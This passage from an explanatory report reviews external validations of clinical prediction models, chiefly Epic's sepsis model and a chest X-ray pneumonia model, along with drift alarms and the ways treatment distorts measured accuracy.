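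No independent team appears to have replicated the study. An outsider can repeat the WildChat replays on any model available through an API, but only someone with access to a company's traffic can check the forecasts against real rates. According to the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources, including monitoring systems and evaluation data. Their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they could cover the replays of employees' coding sessions but not the forecasts for ChatGPT's users.

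## Field studies of medical models in new hospitals and later years

Hospital researchers can often check forecasts about medical models against real use, because patients' records eventually show who fell ill and who died. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's forecasts. In an *external validation*, researchers run an existing model on patients from a hospital or period its developers did not use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The developer's published score serves as the forecast, because a hospital choosing a model often has little other evidence of how well it will work.

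### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company used data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

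*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

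The two AUC figures measure different things, so the new hospital may not be the main reason for the lower one. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise.

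*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result depends on which scores are counted. The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations, also at Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged (%) | Flagged patients with sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79 | 16 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38 | 8 |
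| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20 | 5 |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors ordered treatment or related tests before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Part of the drop in the last row may simply be because the model has less data earlier in a stay.

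Unlabelled records could have shown some of what was new at Michigan, such as differences in patients' ages, laboratory results or how readily doctors order antibiotics, but not the new definition of sepsis, which is a case of concept shift.

### The revised model at other hospitals

Other validations of the original model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest value matches the result of Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, and the highest matches that of a 2023 study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, so differences between hospitals probably don't explain the whole range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models had lower and more variable AUCs in real-world studies than the company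 had reported.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the model this way. The researchers used the same definition of sepsis at every site and set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of cases.

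| Health system | Median stay (days) | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon | 1.25 | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory | 0.2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers call their results consistent with this range, but only Oregon's falls inside it. Michigan's misses by just 0.01. The range is also a weak forecast, because even if all sites were exchangeable, the range of three past results would contain the next site's result only half the time.

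The original model also ran in the background on the same patients. Its results are the better test of how well a model transfers between hospitals, because its coefficients were identical everywhere. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the revised model did better at every site.

Some of the variation between sites probably comes from the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the revised model on 198,494 encounters in a Boston-based health system. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, where sepsis was very rare, so the overall figure is high largely because these patients are easy to separate from sicker ones. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all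 encounters lasted about five hours or less, which suggests many such easy cases. A forecaster could have seen this without knowing who had sepsis.

She would still have needed outcomes to set the threshold, which varied from 14 to 37. She would also have needed to know how quickly each hospital runs blood tests. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

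Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one they had trained the model on, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The AUC varied almost as much across these definitions as it did across the four health systems.

### A chest X-ray model in three hospital systems

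Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. This was a retrospective experiment rather than a study of a deployed system. It used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only about 1% of the others. The table shows the neural networks' AUCs on images not used in training.

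| Trained on | NIH images | Mount Sinai images | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than within the two hospital systems it was trained on, where it scored 0.733 and 0.805. Its drop from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana appears to be the largest only because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai, which raised the pooled score. Ranking images by hospital alone, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861. The pooled score would therefore have been a misleading forecast for a third hospital.

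Comparing networks on the same images shows more clearly how much performance drops when a network is used at a new hospital. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 below the one trained at Mount Sinai. The gap was smaller on NIH's images, where the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 below the NIH one.

Zech and colleagues then varied the training data so that only the pneumonia rates at the two hospital systems differed.

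| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the gap between it and the Indiana score widened. The drop in performance in Indiana is less certain, because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

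Several things differed between the hospital systems:

- **Patients:** Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to leave the ward, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.
- **Equipment:** Technicians placed metal markers in the images in ways that varied by site. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department also used portable machines from different manufacturers.
- **Labels:** Mount Sinai's labelling program counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which was more liberal than the other two sources.

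Unlabelled images would easily have revealed the differences in equipment. A network trained to recognise the source identified over 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 96% of those from Indiana. But such differences are a poor guide to the size of any drop. The NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai and had no statistically significant drop in Indiana, although images from both were clearly different from NIH's. The images could not have revealed the labelling rule.

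Performance can also fall over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The researchers considered vaccination, disease severity, and patients' age and sex as possible causes. Age and sex are normally in the records, but a monitor that used only the X-rays would have no data on vaccination.

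### Alarms for changes in hospital data

A *drift alarm* compares recent data with older data and goes off when they differ by more than chance would explain. Unlike the accuracy estimators discussed earlier, it does not have to measure how well the model performs.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested an alarm that looks for changes in a model's outputs, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The alarm detected differences in patients' age and in where they had been admitted from, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It also detected a difference when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not the reverse. It missed two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive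 version of a third blood test. It also missed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic when comparing whole periods, but detected it in two-week windows around April 2020.

The changes that set off the alarm reduced either the AUC or a precision-based measure, or both. After the changes in blood tests, for example, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. For younger patients, moving a model from community to academic hospitals raised the AUC by 0.07 but lowered the precision-based measure by 0.26, so whether this alarm was justified depends on the measure used.

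These results suggest that alarms can coincide with real harm, but they don't give a reliable rate of false or missed alarms, because the researchers chose a few changes that they had reason to think might matter. To find out how often performance falls without an alarm, a hospital would also have to count outcomes in periods without one.

An operator needs to know both the alarm's detection rate and its false alarm rate. Suppose a model deteriorates in 2 weeks of the year, and a weekly alarm catches both but also goes off in 5% of the other 50 weeks. The operator can expect 2.5 false alarms and 2 true ones, so more than half of her investigations will find no deterioration.

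Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested alarms for chest X-ray classifiers under 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur and altered contrast. An alarm that monitored the classifiers' internal representations of the images went off in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for one that monitored their outputs. In six further tests, the researchers altered the representations without changing any output. The representation alarm went off every time, and the output alarm never did.

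The best signal to monitor depended on the measure of performance. Changes in the average predicted probability were the best guide to increases in the Brier score, but a signal from the internal representations was the best guide to falls in AUC. Real hospital changes may behave differently from artificial ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied a large series of real chest X-rays, and Badea and colleagues cite it as evidence that alarms can detect changes that don't show up in a model's overall performance.

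In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to avoid unnecessary alarms with a monitor that uses disagreement between models. They report few false alarms when a shift is harmless, and say that tests on a large set of internal-medicine records support the method. A monitor without labels would still miss a change in the definition of sepsis, because the patients and the model's scores would stay the same.

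Language models can also read doctors' notes, which adds another input that can change, since the specialized language of notes may differ between specialties. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, a system that combines structured records with a language model. The system caught 68% to 72% of sepsis cases, and 32% to 36% of its alerts were correct. The review describes the pilot as limited in scale, and a single pilot can't show how much these figures would vary between hospitals.

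### When treatment changes the outcome

Field studies count real outcomes, but doctors can change those outcomes by acting on a model's alerts. The more cases they prevent this way, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 60 of these cases, the records will show 140 cases, and the share of correct alerts will appear to be 14% instead of 20%.

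Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these orders can help turn a patient into a recorded case and make itself look correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, which is easier before a hospital has started to rely on a model.

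Field studies also rarely show which change caused a drop in performance. The hospitals in these studies differed in patients, equipment and working practices all at once, and the original Epic studies changed the definition of sepsis as well. Zech and colleagues could isolate the effect of pneumonia rates only by building artificial training sets.

The hospitals that publish results are not a random sample either. In August 2025, 95 organisations used Epic's revised model, and the four in the 2026 study were large health systems able to do such research. A small hospital might have less data for tuning the model, but it might also have fewer of the complex patients for whom sepsis is hardest to predict. The original model's AUCs of 0.63 and 0.47 both came from Michigan, which also had the lowest AUC of the four sites for the revised model. The best-known results on the original model may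 therefore come from a hospital where sepsis is unusually hard to predict.
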